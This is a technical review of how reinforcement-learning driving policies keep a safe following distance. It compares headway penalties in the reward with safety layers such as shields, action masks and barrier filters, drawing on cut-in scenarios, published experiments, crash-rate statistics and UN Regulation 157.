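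Some designers want a car to defend its gap. Hu, Lian and colleagues built a cruise controller that estimates how another driver will respond. The car may accelerate to make the gap look too small if that driver hesitates, but it gives way if the driver is aggressive. In simulation, this improved their safety measure by up to 79.8% over ordinary cruise control. They can add hard safety constraints to the controller's plan, whereas a policy trained only on penalties has none.

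It is also unclear how much a safe gap attracts cut-ins. Althoff and Lösch tested this objection in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using recordings of thousands of vehicles in the United States. They treated each recorded vehicle as an automated one that drove identically but reacted much faster, and argue that its faster reactions would let it drive safely at the distances human drivers keep. If so, an automated car would not need to leave more room than human drivers do, but this depends on its braking as well as its reaction time.

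The mask may leave no safe action, as when the MoE-RM-SRL table allows only "Idle" (keep speed). This last action is safe only in that the table lists it, although Yan and colleagues describe it as safe by construction. If the new leader drives at 25 m/s, "Idle" results in a collision in 3 s, while braking at 1 m/s² avoids one by 2.5 m.

Which fallback avoids more collisions depends on the traffic. Yan and colleagues also tested a system that hands control to the IDM car-following formula when the policy's action is unsafe. In two-lane traffic with forced cut-ins, it avoided collisions in 78.1% of drives, against 38.0% for the plain shield, possibly because the IDM can vary its braking while the shield can only choose from fixed speed changes. In ordinary two-lane traffic, the shield avoided collisions in 100% of drives, against 89.1% for the IDM system.

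Under **the barrier function**, the ego vehicle starts outside the safe set because the cut-in leaves it 24 m short of the safe distance. Proofs like those in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) assume the car starts with enough distance. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the filter requires braking at 9.2 m/s², so a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs slack in the constraint or a separate fallback, as before.

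When $h$ is negative, the same condition requires it to recover at a minimum rate, staying above $-24\,e^{-\alpha t}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the permitted shortfall halves about every 7 s. A designer could therefore use a small $\alpha$ after a cut-in and a larger one in normal following.

Two recent controllers relax the headway requirement in other ways. *Time Shift Governor-Guided MPC with Collision Cone CBFs* (2025) applies a 1.8 s headway barrier to a virtual target, which may be ahead of the real leader. It requires only that the follower not touch the real leader. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) lets headway vary while speeds are changing. It proves that a follower with a safe starting point stays in a safe set if a control gain is high enough, and returns to the normal spacing once the leader holds a constant speed.

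### Restoring the distance within a set time

A workable rule has to cover what the ego vehicle does after another driver takes its distance away. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek (2021), in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, propose one. They define a cut-in as another vehicle's entry into the ego vehicle's lane without respecting the safe distance, and they distinguish three cases:

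- **No cut-in to recover from.** The ego vehicle keeps the safe distance.
- **After a cut-in.** The ego vehicle restores the safe distance within a "clearing time" chosen by the designer, provided that the new leader brakes no harder than an assumed rate.
- **Unavoidable collision.** The ego vehicle brakes fully to reduce the impact.

In the tests, the leader was assumed to brake at 2 m/s² after a cut-in, compared with 10.5 m/s² in normal following. The weaker assumption makes it possible to find a plan that avoids a collision. In the 15 m example, an ego vehicle that brakes at up to 4 m/s² cannot avoid hitting a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², but it can if the leader brakes at 2 m/s².

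Suppose the clearing time is 6 s and the goal is a headway of 1.3 s. If the new leader stays at 30 m/s, it is enough for the ego vehicle to brake at 1 m/s². If the new leader brakes at 2 m/s² throughout, the ego vehicle has to brake at about 2.3 m/s². If the leader brakes harder than assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the controller drops its comfort limits to regain the distance as soon as it can. *Resilience in Platoons of Cooperative Heterogeneous Vehicles* (2023) uses the same kind of recovery controller for groups of vehicles that drive close together.

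Althoff and colleagues tested their controller with 31 people in a BMW driving simulator, comparing it with a cruise controller that aims for a headway of 1.8 s and does not account for vehicles cutting in. After an aggressive cut-in, participants rated their feeling of safety at 3.7 out of 5 with the new controller and 3.1 with the comparison controller. The difference was larger when a faster car moved in smoothly, with comfort rated 4.7 against 2.2. In that case, 81% of participants thought the comparison controller braked unnecessarily or too sharply, against 3% for the new one. The safe distance behind a faster leader is short, so the new controller had little reason to brake, while a fixed headway target required braking.

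Their safety layer can be used with any controller, including a neural network, although they tested it with a conventional predictive one. A designer could also add the clearing time to a headway penalty, so that a cut-in incurs no penalty until that time has passed. In the example, a policy that brakes at 1 m/s² would then receive no headway penalty, and it would have less incentive to close its gap beforehand. The training program would have to detect which violations another driver caused.

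### Who caused the violation

This is easy when the ego vehicle stays in its lane, the case Althoff and colleagues cover, but harder when it and another car both change lanes. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into the empty middle lane of a three-lane highway from the left, and another car moves in from the right. They end up 10 m apart, with the ego vehicle behind.

Under one possible rule, the car that crossed the lane marking last is at fault for the violation. If the other car crossed 0.2 s before the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is at fault. But at a sideways speed of 0.7 m/s, an error of 0.2 m in the other car's measured position shifts its crossing time by almost 0.3 s, enough to change which car is found at fault. Under another rule, the car behind is always at fault. That avoids the timing problem, but it puts the car that was cut off at fault in every cut-in.

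Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base RSS on the duty of care in tort law. They want the car never to be part of the cause of an accident, and also to compensate for other drivers' "reasonable" mistakes. An ego vehicle therefore has to respond to a cut-in even if it did nothing wrong. But someone must decide which cut-ins are reasonable mistakes, and so how much room the car should keep for them.

The question of fault also affects testing. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles in highways* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a learning program controls the other road users and tries to produce a crash. In an early experiment, most of the crashes came from pedestrians walking into a car that had already stopped. Corso and colleagues (2019) then added RSS to the program's reward, and it found a wider range of crashes in which the car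 acted improperly. Trinh and colleagues reward surrounding vehicles for getting close to the ego vehicle while staying safe from one another. Their reward does not depend on fault, so a tester would still have to sort the resulting crashes by cause.

Yan and colleagues do not separate crashes by cause either. In their tests with forced cut-ins, an aggressive driver near the ego car changed lanes with probability 1 in 9, a cautious driver with probability 1 in 27, and a normal driver never did. Some of these lane changes could begin within 10 m of the ego car. The 13.4% crash rate on the three-lane road may therefore include crashes that no action could have prevented, so it does not measure how often the system broke its own rules.

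### A lane change abandoned halfway

In a single lane, a stored stopping plan can ensure that the vehicle always has a permitted action (recursive feasibility). *Distributed control of vehicle strings under finite-time and safety specifications* (2017) likewise sets its following distance so that a vehicle can always stop safely, whatever the vehicle ahead does. During a lane change, the plan has to work in two lanes.

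Suppose the rule requires a headway of 1 s for the ego vehicle and for any car behind it. All vehicles drive at 28 m/s, the leader is 40 m ahead, the follower is 35 m behind, and the next lane is clear. Every test passes, so the ego vehicle starts a five-second lane change. Halfway through, two things have happened:

- A car from the far lane has entered the target lane 12 m ahead, which leaves a headway of 0.43 s if the ego vehicle continues.
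- The follower in the old lane has accelerated at 2 m/s² into the space that seemed to be opening up. It now drives at 33 m/s, 28.75 m behind, so returning would leave it with a headway of 0.87 s.

The vehicle cannot keep the required distance in either lane, and braking would further shorten the gap behind it. The rule permitted the lane change at the start, but the change led to a state in which no action is permitted.

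The ego vehicle has to reserve enough room to return. If the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² for 2.5 s, it gains 6.25 m and then needs 33 m of headway, so the gap behind must be at least 39 m at the start instead of 28 m. The driver's reaction time when the ego vehicle turns back adds to the required gap. The ego vehicle should also continue past the halfway point only if it has a plan to complete the lane change or return.

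When the Ford shield cancels a lane change, it can steer back into space that another car has already taken, because it checks the vehicle behind only in the target lane.

If a car is halfway between lanes and both gaps behind are too short, a rule in MoE-RM-SRL steers it toward the lane where the vehicle behind is farther away. This rule applies only when the system carries out a lane-change action, but the table of allowed actions forbids that action if the gap behind in the target lane is too short. As published, the full system should therefore never reach this rule. It picks a speed action instead, which also steers the car back to the lane it currently occupies, even if the vehicle behind has moved closer.

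### The vehicle behind

Hard braking quickly restores the gap ahead but shortens the gap behind. Suppose all vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s and a car is 20 m behind the ego vehicle when the 15 m cut-in happens. The following driver starts braking 1.5 s after the ego vehicle does, and brakes equally hard. The gap behind shrinks by 1.5 s times the speed that the ego vehicle loses.

| Ego braking | Time to restore 1.3 s ahead | Speed lost | Gap left behind |
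|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 5.7 s | 5.7 m/s | 11.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 3.8 s | 7.5 m/s | 8.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.4 s | 9.6 m/s | 5.6 m |
| 9.2 m/s² | 1.3 s | 12.2 m/s | 1.7 m |

The last row shows what the headway barrier requires with $\alpha$ = 0.5. If the driver behind brakes at only 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle holds its new speed, the two vehicles collide at nearly 6 m/s. The filter's correction of a short headway would then have caused a crash, even though the car ahead was not slowing down.

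Althoff and colleagues give this as one reason not to demand emergency braking after every cut-in. The other is that passengers should not suffer for another driver's fault. Their emergency manoeuvre also increases braking gradually, which gives the driver behind more time to respond.

Gentle braking is not always the safer choice. Behind a new leader at 25 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² leaves only 2.5 m at the closest point, and any further braking by the leader could use that up. A rule based only on the gap ahead cannot balance this risk against the risk of being hit from behind, and neither can a reward with no term for the vehicle behind.

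### Sensor error, delay and road friction

A safety layer can also permit an unsafe action because its information is wrong. Althoff and colleagues account for measurement error by assuming the worst values within an interval around each measurement. They suggest four standard deviations as one option for the interval.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 m for the measured gap and 0.25 m/s for the leader's measured speed. At four standard deviations, the leader may be 2 m closer and 1 m/s slower than measured. If it brakes at 8 m/s² from 29 m/s instead of 30 m/s, it stops 3.7 m sooner. Together these errors add a margin of 5.7 m to the 86 m calculated earlier for an ego vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² after 1 s. A plain headway rule needs only the 2 m margin because it does not use the leader's speed.

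An interval of ±4 standard deviations covers 99.994% of measurements if the errors are normally distributed. At ten independent measurements per second, one falls outside the interval about every 26 minutes, and about half of those errors are in the dangerous direction. The interval also gives no protection if the sensors miss a vehicle.

The braking system also introduces error. In more than 50 runs of a detailed braking simulation, Althoff and colleagues found that actual acceleration differed from commanded acceleration by up to 0.75 m/s². A car commanded to brake at 10 m/s² could therefore brake at only 9.25 m/s², which lengthens a stop from 30 m/s by 3.6 m.

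Delay adds distance in proportion to speed, so each 0.1 s adds 3 m at 30 m/s. In a cut-in, the ego vehicle also keeps responding to its old leader until it registers the new one. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) modelled this with control settings fitted to data from commercial cruise controllers. The ego vehicle followed its old leader during the delay and then braked as hard as it could. Delay raised the collision risk most when the other car cut in aggressively or was slower than the ego vehicle.

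Recognising the cut-in 0.6 s earlier lowered the risk by 91% in highly adverse cases, and 2 s of anticipation nearly eliminated the risk in aggressive cut-ins. These results assume the prediction is correct. Althoff and colleagues predict a cut-in when a car has been more than 0.4 m off its lane centre and angled by more than 2 degrees for half a second. Lower thresholds would give earlier warnings, but the ego vehicle would also brake more often for cars that never leave their lane, and this braking endangers the vehicle behind.

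A learned policy can develop its own margin for sensor errors and delays if its training includes them. With a headway penalty, the size of that margin depends on how the penalty is weighted against speed. Training on exact positions does not reward a policy for leaving such a margin. The crash rates that Yan and colleagues report for forced cut-ins do not include the effect of sensing error, because their system used exact positions and speeds.

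Low friction has a larger effect than any of these errors. If a slippery road halves the braking of both vehicles, from 4 to 2 m/s² for the ego vehicle and from 8 to 4 m/s² for the leader, the difference between their stopping distances doubles from 56 m to 112 m. With a 1 s response time, the safe distance at 30 m/s grows from 86 m to about 142 m, a headway of 4.75 s. A fixed threshold of 1.3 s does not adjust for friction, whether it is used in a penalty or in a safety layer.

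## Experiments that compare penalties with safety layers

Most of the crash rates so far come from studies of a single mechanism. A direct comparison of penalties and safety layers has to test both on the same task, with the same traffic and learning algorithm. Few driving studies do this, and most of them count crashes instead of short headways.

### The same task with a penalty or a layer

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) used the traffic simulator SUMO to train a car to join a platoon, a row of automated vehicles driving close together at a common speed. The car started in the outer lane of a two-lane highway, where half the vehicles were automated and half followed a model of human driving. Only automated platoons used the inner lane. Every 0.5 s, the policy either changed lanes or chose one of five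 accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s².

The main rewards and penalties were:

- 100 points for joining directly behind the chosen platoon;
- −50 for joining in the wrong place or running out of road;
- −10,000 for a collision;
- −100 for joining with a time to collision below 2 s to the new vehicle ahead or behind;
- −50 for a time to collision below 1 s while staying in the outer lane.

A risky join therefore earns 100 − 100 = 0 points, which is still better than the −50 for running out of road. When the car is about to run out of road, a risky join has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 0.5%. Without the time-to-collision penalty, that threshold would be about 1.5%. The penalty makes the policy more careful, but the policy will still make a risky join if the chance of a crash is low enough.

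Yin and colleagues compared DQN, DDQN (a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values) and PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They trained each algorithm for a million decisions. In the tests, each lane carried between 500 and 2,000 vehicles per hour.

With the time-to-collision penalty, PPO joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts at every traffic level and crashed in fewer than 1%. Most collision rates were higher without the penalty. But with 2,000 vehicles per hour in the platoon lane, the same penalty weights caused the success rates of DQN and DDQN to fall below 90%, which did not happen when they were trained without the penalty.

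They then added a shield with the same 2 s and 1 s thresholds to the versions without the time-to-collision penalty. The collision penalty stayed in the reward. They tested the shield only with 2,000 vehicles per hour in the platoon lane, where the unshielded versions crashed most.

| Algorithm with shield | Outer-lane vehicles per hour | Success | Failure | Collision | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
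| DQN | 500 | 93.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| DQN | 1,000 | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| DQN | 1,500 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DQN | 2,000 | 91.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| DDQN | 500 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| DDQN | 1,000 | 96.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| DDQN | 1,500 | 96.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| DDQN | 2,000 | 95.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| PPO | 500 | 94.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
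| PPO | 1,000 | 96.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| PPO | 1,500 | 96.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| PPO | 2,000 | 96.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The shield turned nearly all collisions, and a few risky joins that would have succeeded, into abandoned attempts. As a result, PPO's rate of successful joins was about 1 to 3 percentage points lower with the shield than with the penalty. DQN and DDQN did better with the shield than with the penalty. Yin and colleagues conclude that the shield guaranteed collision-free joining for DQN and DDQN, but the table supports this only for the attempts they tested. Even with the shield, PPO crashed in 0.1% of attempts in the heaviest traffic. Yin and colleagues do not report the number of test attempts or training runs, and they did not test the penalty and the shield together.

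The experiment provides little evidence about headway. A car that settles 10 m behind the platoon incurs no penalty for its spacing, and at 30 m/s that is a headway of 0.33 s at most. A cooperative controller then closes the distance to about 5 m. Platoons are designed for such short distances, and their members coordinate their speeds. The platoon lane also contained no human drivers, who might have braked or cut in unexpectedly.

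Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, took their traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, instead of simulating drivers. They removed one vehicle from each recording, which lasted about 12.5 s, and the learning car had to drive from that vehicle's starting point to its final position. The policy chose between going straight and changing lanes to the left or right.

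The reward subtracted 100 for a crash and penalised any gap $d$ below the safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$:

$$r_{\text{dist}} = -10\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d} - 1\right)$$

The penalty is 10 at half the safe distance and 90 at a tenth of it. Unlike the Ford curve, the penalty keeps getting steeper as the gap closes, so this is a fairly demanding test of what a distance penalty can do.

Some of the policies also had a safety layer, which checked each action as follows:

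1. A planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 s for the action and adds full braking at the end.
2. A prediction tool calculates every position that the surrounding vehicles could reach within physical limits and traffic rules.
3. The layer permits the action only if one of its trajectories avoids all these positions and ends in a state that stays safe.

If no action passes the safety layer's check, the adaptive cruise controller by Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek takes over. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained two kinds of network, one with a memory of earlier time steps, and trained each kind with and without the layer.

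| Policy | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only, network with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Penalties only, network without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Safety layer, network with memory | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Safety layer, network without memory | 0.0% | 75.4% |

Each drive lasted 12.5 s, so collision rates of around 1% correspond to one collision every 16 to 26 minutes of driving. These rates exclude collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as a replayed car running into it from behind.

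This experiment also measured distance. The policies trained with penalties alone violated the safe distance more than the human drivers they replaced, while the policies with the layer never violated it, in training or in testing. This comparison is the most direct evidence for a safety layer over a distance penalty, although the safe distance was very short. The formula assumes a reaction time of 0.32 s and braking of 11.5 m/s² by both vehicles, so behind a leader at the same speed it requires a headway of only 0.32 s, or 9.6 m at 30 m/s. A policy that kept a 0.4 s headway behind such a leader would not violate the safe distance.

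The layer made the car more cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted positions of other vehicles left little free space. This caution probably explains most of the missed goals. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the approach to intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. Wang and Althoff compared a related layer with one based on control barrier functions.

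### Removing the layer after training

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested how a policy behaves without the safety layer it trained with, a question the earlier comparisons of masks and shields did not answer. Their two policies trained with a layer crashed in 23% and 27% of drives when it was removed, compared with about 1% for the policies that had never had one.

Both groups trained with the same crash and distance penalties, but the safety layer kept the policies trained with it from triggering them. A designer who adds a layer during training therefore cannot assume that the penalties still provide a backup.

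Policies trained without the safety layer had no collisions once it was added, and they reached the goal in 87% of drives, about as often as the better of the two policies trained with it. If training takes place entirely in simulation, a designer can add the layer after training.

Training with a safety layer can also save time, but only if the layer doesn't slow each step too much. In one experiment, the layer cut training from three million steps to one million but increased the time per step from 0.112 s to 5.46 s, so training took about 16 times as long. In the Ford system, by contrast, only the shielded version learned to drive, and its check was a simple formula. The best choice probably depends on how long the check takes and how quickly the policy crashes without it.

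Training with a safety layer can still produce a good policy if the training program records the layer's corrections suitably. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of recording them on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. The experiments covered five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each, and three kinds of safety layer: replacement (a shield), projection (a filter that picks the closest safe action) and masking.

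None of the layers allowed a violation, but the algorithms without a layer still violated the safety limits after their training had converged. The drone's reward depended only on its distance from a target state and the size of its control inputs, with no penalty for leaving the safe region, so the result is weak evidence about penalties.

The comparison of training records is more useful here. It covers the three options described earlier (the corrected action, the policy's own choice, and that choice with a penalty for triggering the layer) and a fourth that stores both the penalised choice and the corrected action.

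Storing the policy's own choice with an extra penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both shields and projection. It also outperformed the average of the algorithms that had no safety layer. Storing the corrected action, alone or together with the penalised choice, reduced performance with a shield but improved it with projection.

The Ford system stores both actions, which seemed the best way to teach a policy the shield's rules. This benchmark suggests that storing only the penalised choice might work better, although stabilising a drone is very different from highway driving. It also shows that a penalty can be useful alongside a safety layer, because it discourages the policy from relying on the layer to enforce the limit.

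### Restricting the learning target

A layer that acts only when the car carries out an action can also give the policy a false picture of the future. Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over all actions there, including those that a mask will forbid. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next state offers "faster" with a value of 12 and "keep speed" with a value of 10. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. If the mask will forbid "faster", the target should be $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so 11.8 is an overestimate.

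Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, restrict the maximum to the set of safe actions, $S(s')$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s', a')$$

The method applies the same restriction when the car drives. In the example the target becomes 10.

Applying the mask to the training targets, as well as at execution, can change which route the car takes. Suppose the left lane leads either to a short gap worth 3 points, which the mask will reject, or to a slow position worth 1 point. Staying in the present lane is worth 2 points. Ordinary Q-learning values the left lane at 3 points, so the car moves left, the mask blocks the gap, and the car gets 1 point. With restricted targets, the left lane is valued at only 1 point, so the car stays in its lane and gets 2. Kalweit and colleagues use a small decision problem with these three returns to prove that a check at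 execution alone can miss the best safe policy.

An experiment on a larger version of this problem compared restricted targets with an infinitely large penalty for entering an unsafe state. Restricted targets needed 25% fewer samples with one tempting unsafe branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. The penalised method must learn which branches are unsafe, while the method with restricted targets is given that information from the start. The saving therefore depends on having a correct list of safe actions.

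The driving experiment used SUMO with 20 to 80 vehicles. The policy could keep its lane or move left or right, and the reward measured how close the car was to its desired speed. All methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps, and the results are averages over ten training runs. There were three constraints:

- a safety check on lane changes, based on predicted movements and the IDM car-following formula;
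- a rule to keep right when there was a long enough gap ahead;
- a limit of two lane changes in 10 s.

Kalweit and colleagues treat the last of these as a multi-step constraint. A network predicts the undiscounted number of lane changes the policy will make over the next five decisions, and the method excludes actions whose predicted number exceeds the limit. A designer could limit headway violations over the next 10 s in the same way. Unlike a discounted limit, this would count later violations as much as earlier ones, but it would only be as reliable as the network's prediction.

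Only the constrained method satisfied every constraint at every step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. Policies with penalties in the reward or in the training error varied widely between runs. Among the 50 combinations of weights tested for each of these two approaches, only slow policies broke few rules. The version that applied the constraints only at execution never changed lanes.

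The result is weaker evidence against headway penalties than it appears. The safety check was also active for the penalised policies, so the penalties had to enforce only the rules on keeping right and changing lanes. SUMO's controller set the acceleration and kept the distance to the vehicle ahead. Kalweit and colleagues describe one baseline as Lagrangian, but it used fixed weights found by random search rather than a multiplier that adjusts to the measured violations.

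The constrained method was also trained on about 20,000 steps from the highD recordings. In simulated tests with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, this version matched the one trained in SUMO, but their results diverged with 50 or more.

### A one-second rule in the reward

None of these experiments measures how well a penalty enforces a typical minimum headway. Ran, Liang and Liu (2025), in *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks*, come closer, although they did not test a safety layer. They trained a DQN to drive between 90 and 120 km/h on a simulated five-lane highway with 2,100 other vehicles per hour. After each lane change, the reward was

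$$r_{\text{gap}} = \begin{cases} -5 & \text{if the headway is 1 s or less} \\ +2 & \text{if it is more than 1 s} \end{cases}$$

A collision replaced the whole reward for that step with −10. The safety reward consisted of these two terms together.

| Over 600 training episodes | Without the safety reward | With the safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 168 | 43 |
| Lane changes that ended too close | about 60% | about 10% |

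The penalty greatly reduced violations, but roughly one in ten lane changes still fell below the limit. There were 28 collisions per 100 episodes without the safety reward and 7 with it. These figures come from training, so they include crashes from early exploration, and Ran and colleagues report no separate test of the finished policy. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the headway term, because the version without the safety reward had no collision penalty either.

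The bonus for safe lane changes gives the policy an incentive to change lanes even when it doesn't need to. If a share $q$ of lane changes ends too close, the average reward per lane change is $2(1-q) - 5q$, which is positive as long as $q$ is below about 29%. At the reported rate of 9.4%, each lane change earns 1.34 points on average, while a policy that never changed lanes would earn nothing from this term. Ran and colleagues say they set the bonus at 2 because a large bonus could encourage too many lane changes, but they do not report how many the policy made.

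They also compared the policy with SUMO's standard lane-changing model and two other learned systems. The standard model ended too close in 37.9% of lane changes and had 115 collisions. The two learned systems ended too close in 12.9% and 9.8%, with 41 and 40 collisions. Ran and colleagues' policy had the lowest violation rate but slightly more collisions than either learned system. The differences in collisions among the three learned systems could easily be chance, but they are not evidence that fewer short headways meant fewer crashes. The rule checks only the vehicle ahead, and only after a lane change.

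### The results side by side

The table adds the two-lane test with forced cut-ins by Yan and colleagues, described earlier.

| Study | Task | Penalties without a layer | With a safety layer | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Joining a platoon | PPO crashed in under 1% of attempts | 0% to 0.1% crashed | Not reported as headway |
| Krasowski, Wang and Althoff | Lane changes in recorded traffic | 0.8% to 1.3% of drives crashed | None crashed | Violations only without the layer |
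| Kalweit and colleagues | Lane changes in SUMO | Not tested | No violations of the lane-change check | A separate controller kept it |
| Ran and colleagues | Lane changes in SUMO | 43 crashes in 600 training episodes | Not tested | 9.4% of lane changes too close |
| Yan and colleagues | Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 95.0% of drives crashed | 62.0% with a shield, 7.1% with the full system | Not reported |

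In every experiment that tried both approaches, the safety layer reduced crashes. The reduction ranged from under one percentage point to almost 88, so it depends heavily on the traffic and on how well the penalised policy had learned. The plain DQN that crashed in 95% of drives is a poor measure of what penalties can achieve, because the best self-play policies rarely crash.

The penalties in these comparisons may have been too weak. Yin et al. and Krasowski et al. each report results for a single set of weights, and only Kalweit et al. searched widely. Outside driving, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a better design. It gives the penalised policies the same network settings, starting states and ten training seeds as its own method, and it includes penalty weights of 1 and 1,000. A driving experiment that varied the headway weight this widely could show whether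 violations level off above zero or keep falling as the weight increases.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues list 18 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning for automated driving and mark only two as including physical experiments. The highD tests use real trajectories, but the recorded drivers cannot respond to the learning car.

### How much a test without crashes can show

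If a policy crashes with probability $p$ per drive, the chance of completing $n$ independent drives without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The highest crash rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Drives without a crash | Highest compatible crash rate |
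|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

The single entry of 0.1% in the platoon study gives a rough idea of how many attempts were made. If it represents one collision, rounding implies between about 670 and 2,000 attempts. If each condition had that many, the entries of 0.0% are compatible with true collision rates of up to 0.45% for 670 attempts, or 0.15% for 2,000. The penalised PPO policy's rate was under 1%, so in some conditions the two rates may be closer than they look.

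A comparison with human drivers needs far more data. The US rate of police-reported crashes mentioned earlier is one per 800,000 km. To show at 95% confidence that its crash rate is lower, a policy would have to drive 2.4 million km without a crash. At 100 km/h that takes 24,000 hours, or nearly seven million drives of 12.5 s. Crash rates are hard to measure because crashes are rare, which also makes crashes hard to learn from, as the variance argument of 2016 describes.

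The calculation also assumes that the drives are independent and resemble real traffic. The 3,600 time steps in an hour of driving at one decision per second are not independent tests, because a car that is following safely now will probably still be doing so a second later. Testing one trained policy on $n$ drives also doesn't measure how often training produces a bad policy. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, up to 26% of future runs could still fail.

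A safety layer with a proof does not depend on this statistic in the same way, because testing only has to check the layer's specification and assumptions. Simulated traffic may not be able to check them. If no simulated driver brakes harder than the proof assumes, even a million simulated drives without a collision cannot show whether real drivers do.

Headway violations are much easier to test than crashes because they are more common. An experiment would need about 430 lane changes per system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in violations from 10% to 5%. It would need about 470,000 drives per system for the same chance of detecting a drop in crashes from one in 10,000 drives to one in 20,000.

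## Following distance in regulations and deployed systems

Manufacturers, unlike researchers, have to meet headway thresholds set by regulators. The most specific international rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. These systems steer, accelerate and brake without driver input at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The figures below come from the version that took effect in January 2023. A later supplement limited the roads on which these systems may change lanes, according to *UN R157* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations.

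### Minimum distances up to 60 km/h

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time headway, which itself rises with speed. The table compares these distances with those from two thresholds common in research, 1.0 s and 1.3 s.

| Speed | Minimum headway, cars and vans | Minimum gap, cars and vans | Gap at 1.0 s | Gap at 1.3 s | Minimum headway, buses and heavier trucks |
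|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 2.8 m | 3.6 m | 1.4 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 8.3 m | 10.8 m | 1.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 13.9 m | 18.1 m | 2.2 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 16.7 m | 21.7 m | 2.4 s |

The gap must also be at least 2 m for cars and vans, and 2.4 m for heavier vehicles. Without this minimum, a headway rule would allow almost no gap in a slow queue.

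The 1.0 s threshold in the rewards by Hou and Graf and by Ran and colleagues is too short for a car at any speed in the table. The Ford system's 1.3 s is enough up to 30 km/h but 5 m too short at 60 km/h. Pathare and colleagues let their truck choose from three headways, and only the longest, 3 s, would meet the truck minimum at 60 km/h.

The minimum gap may still be too short for an emergency stop. With the braking rates used earlier (8 m/s² for the leader and 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle, after a 1 s response time), a car at 60 km/h needs 34 m, but the required minimum is only 26.7 m. A separate paragraph of the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in too close. In this example, the car must therefore brake at about 5.1 m/s² after a 1 s response, respond faster, or keep more than the minimum gap.

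### Above 60 km/h

The regulation gives no headway for higher speeds and instead requires the system to comply with the minimum following distance in the country where it is driving. The highway studies described earlier mostly concern these higher speeds, so there is no single international value to check their thresholds against.

A safety layer can load a new minimum following distance when the car crosses a border, but a policy trained with a penalty below 1.3 s has learned only that threshold. A designer who needs 2 s has to retrain the policy or make the threshold one of its inputs from the start. Sisask and colleagues similarly gave their self-play network its penalty weights as inputs.

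The duty to avoid hitting a braking leader still applies at these speeds, and it can be stricter than the local minimum following distance. At 108 km/h, a headway of 1.3 s is a gap of 39 m. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responds after 1 s, the ego vehicle has to brake at 6.9 m/s² to avoid a crash, which it might not be able to do on a wet road.

### Cut-ins

A car does not violate the regulation if the gap shortens temporarily because another vehicle cuts in or the vehicle ahead brakes. The car must restore the distance "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking", unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. It must also try not to amplify speed changes, because each following driver may otherwise brake harder than the one in front.

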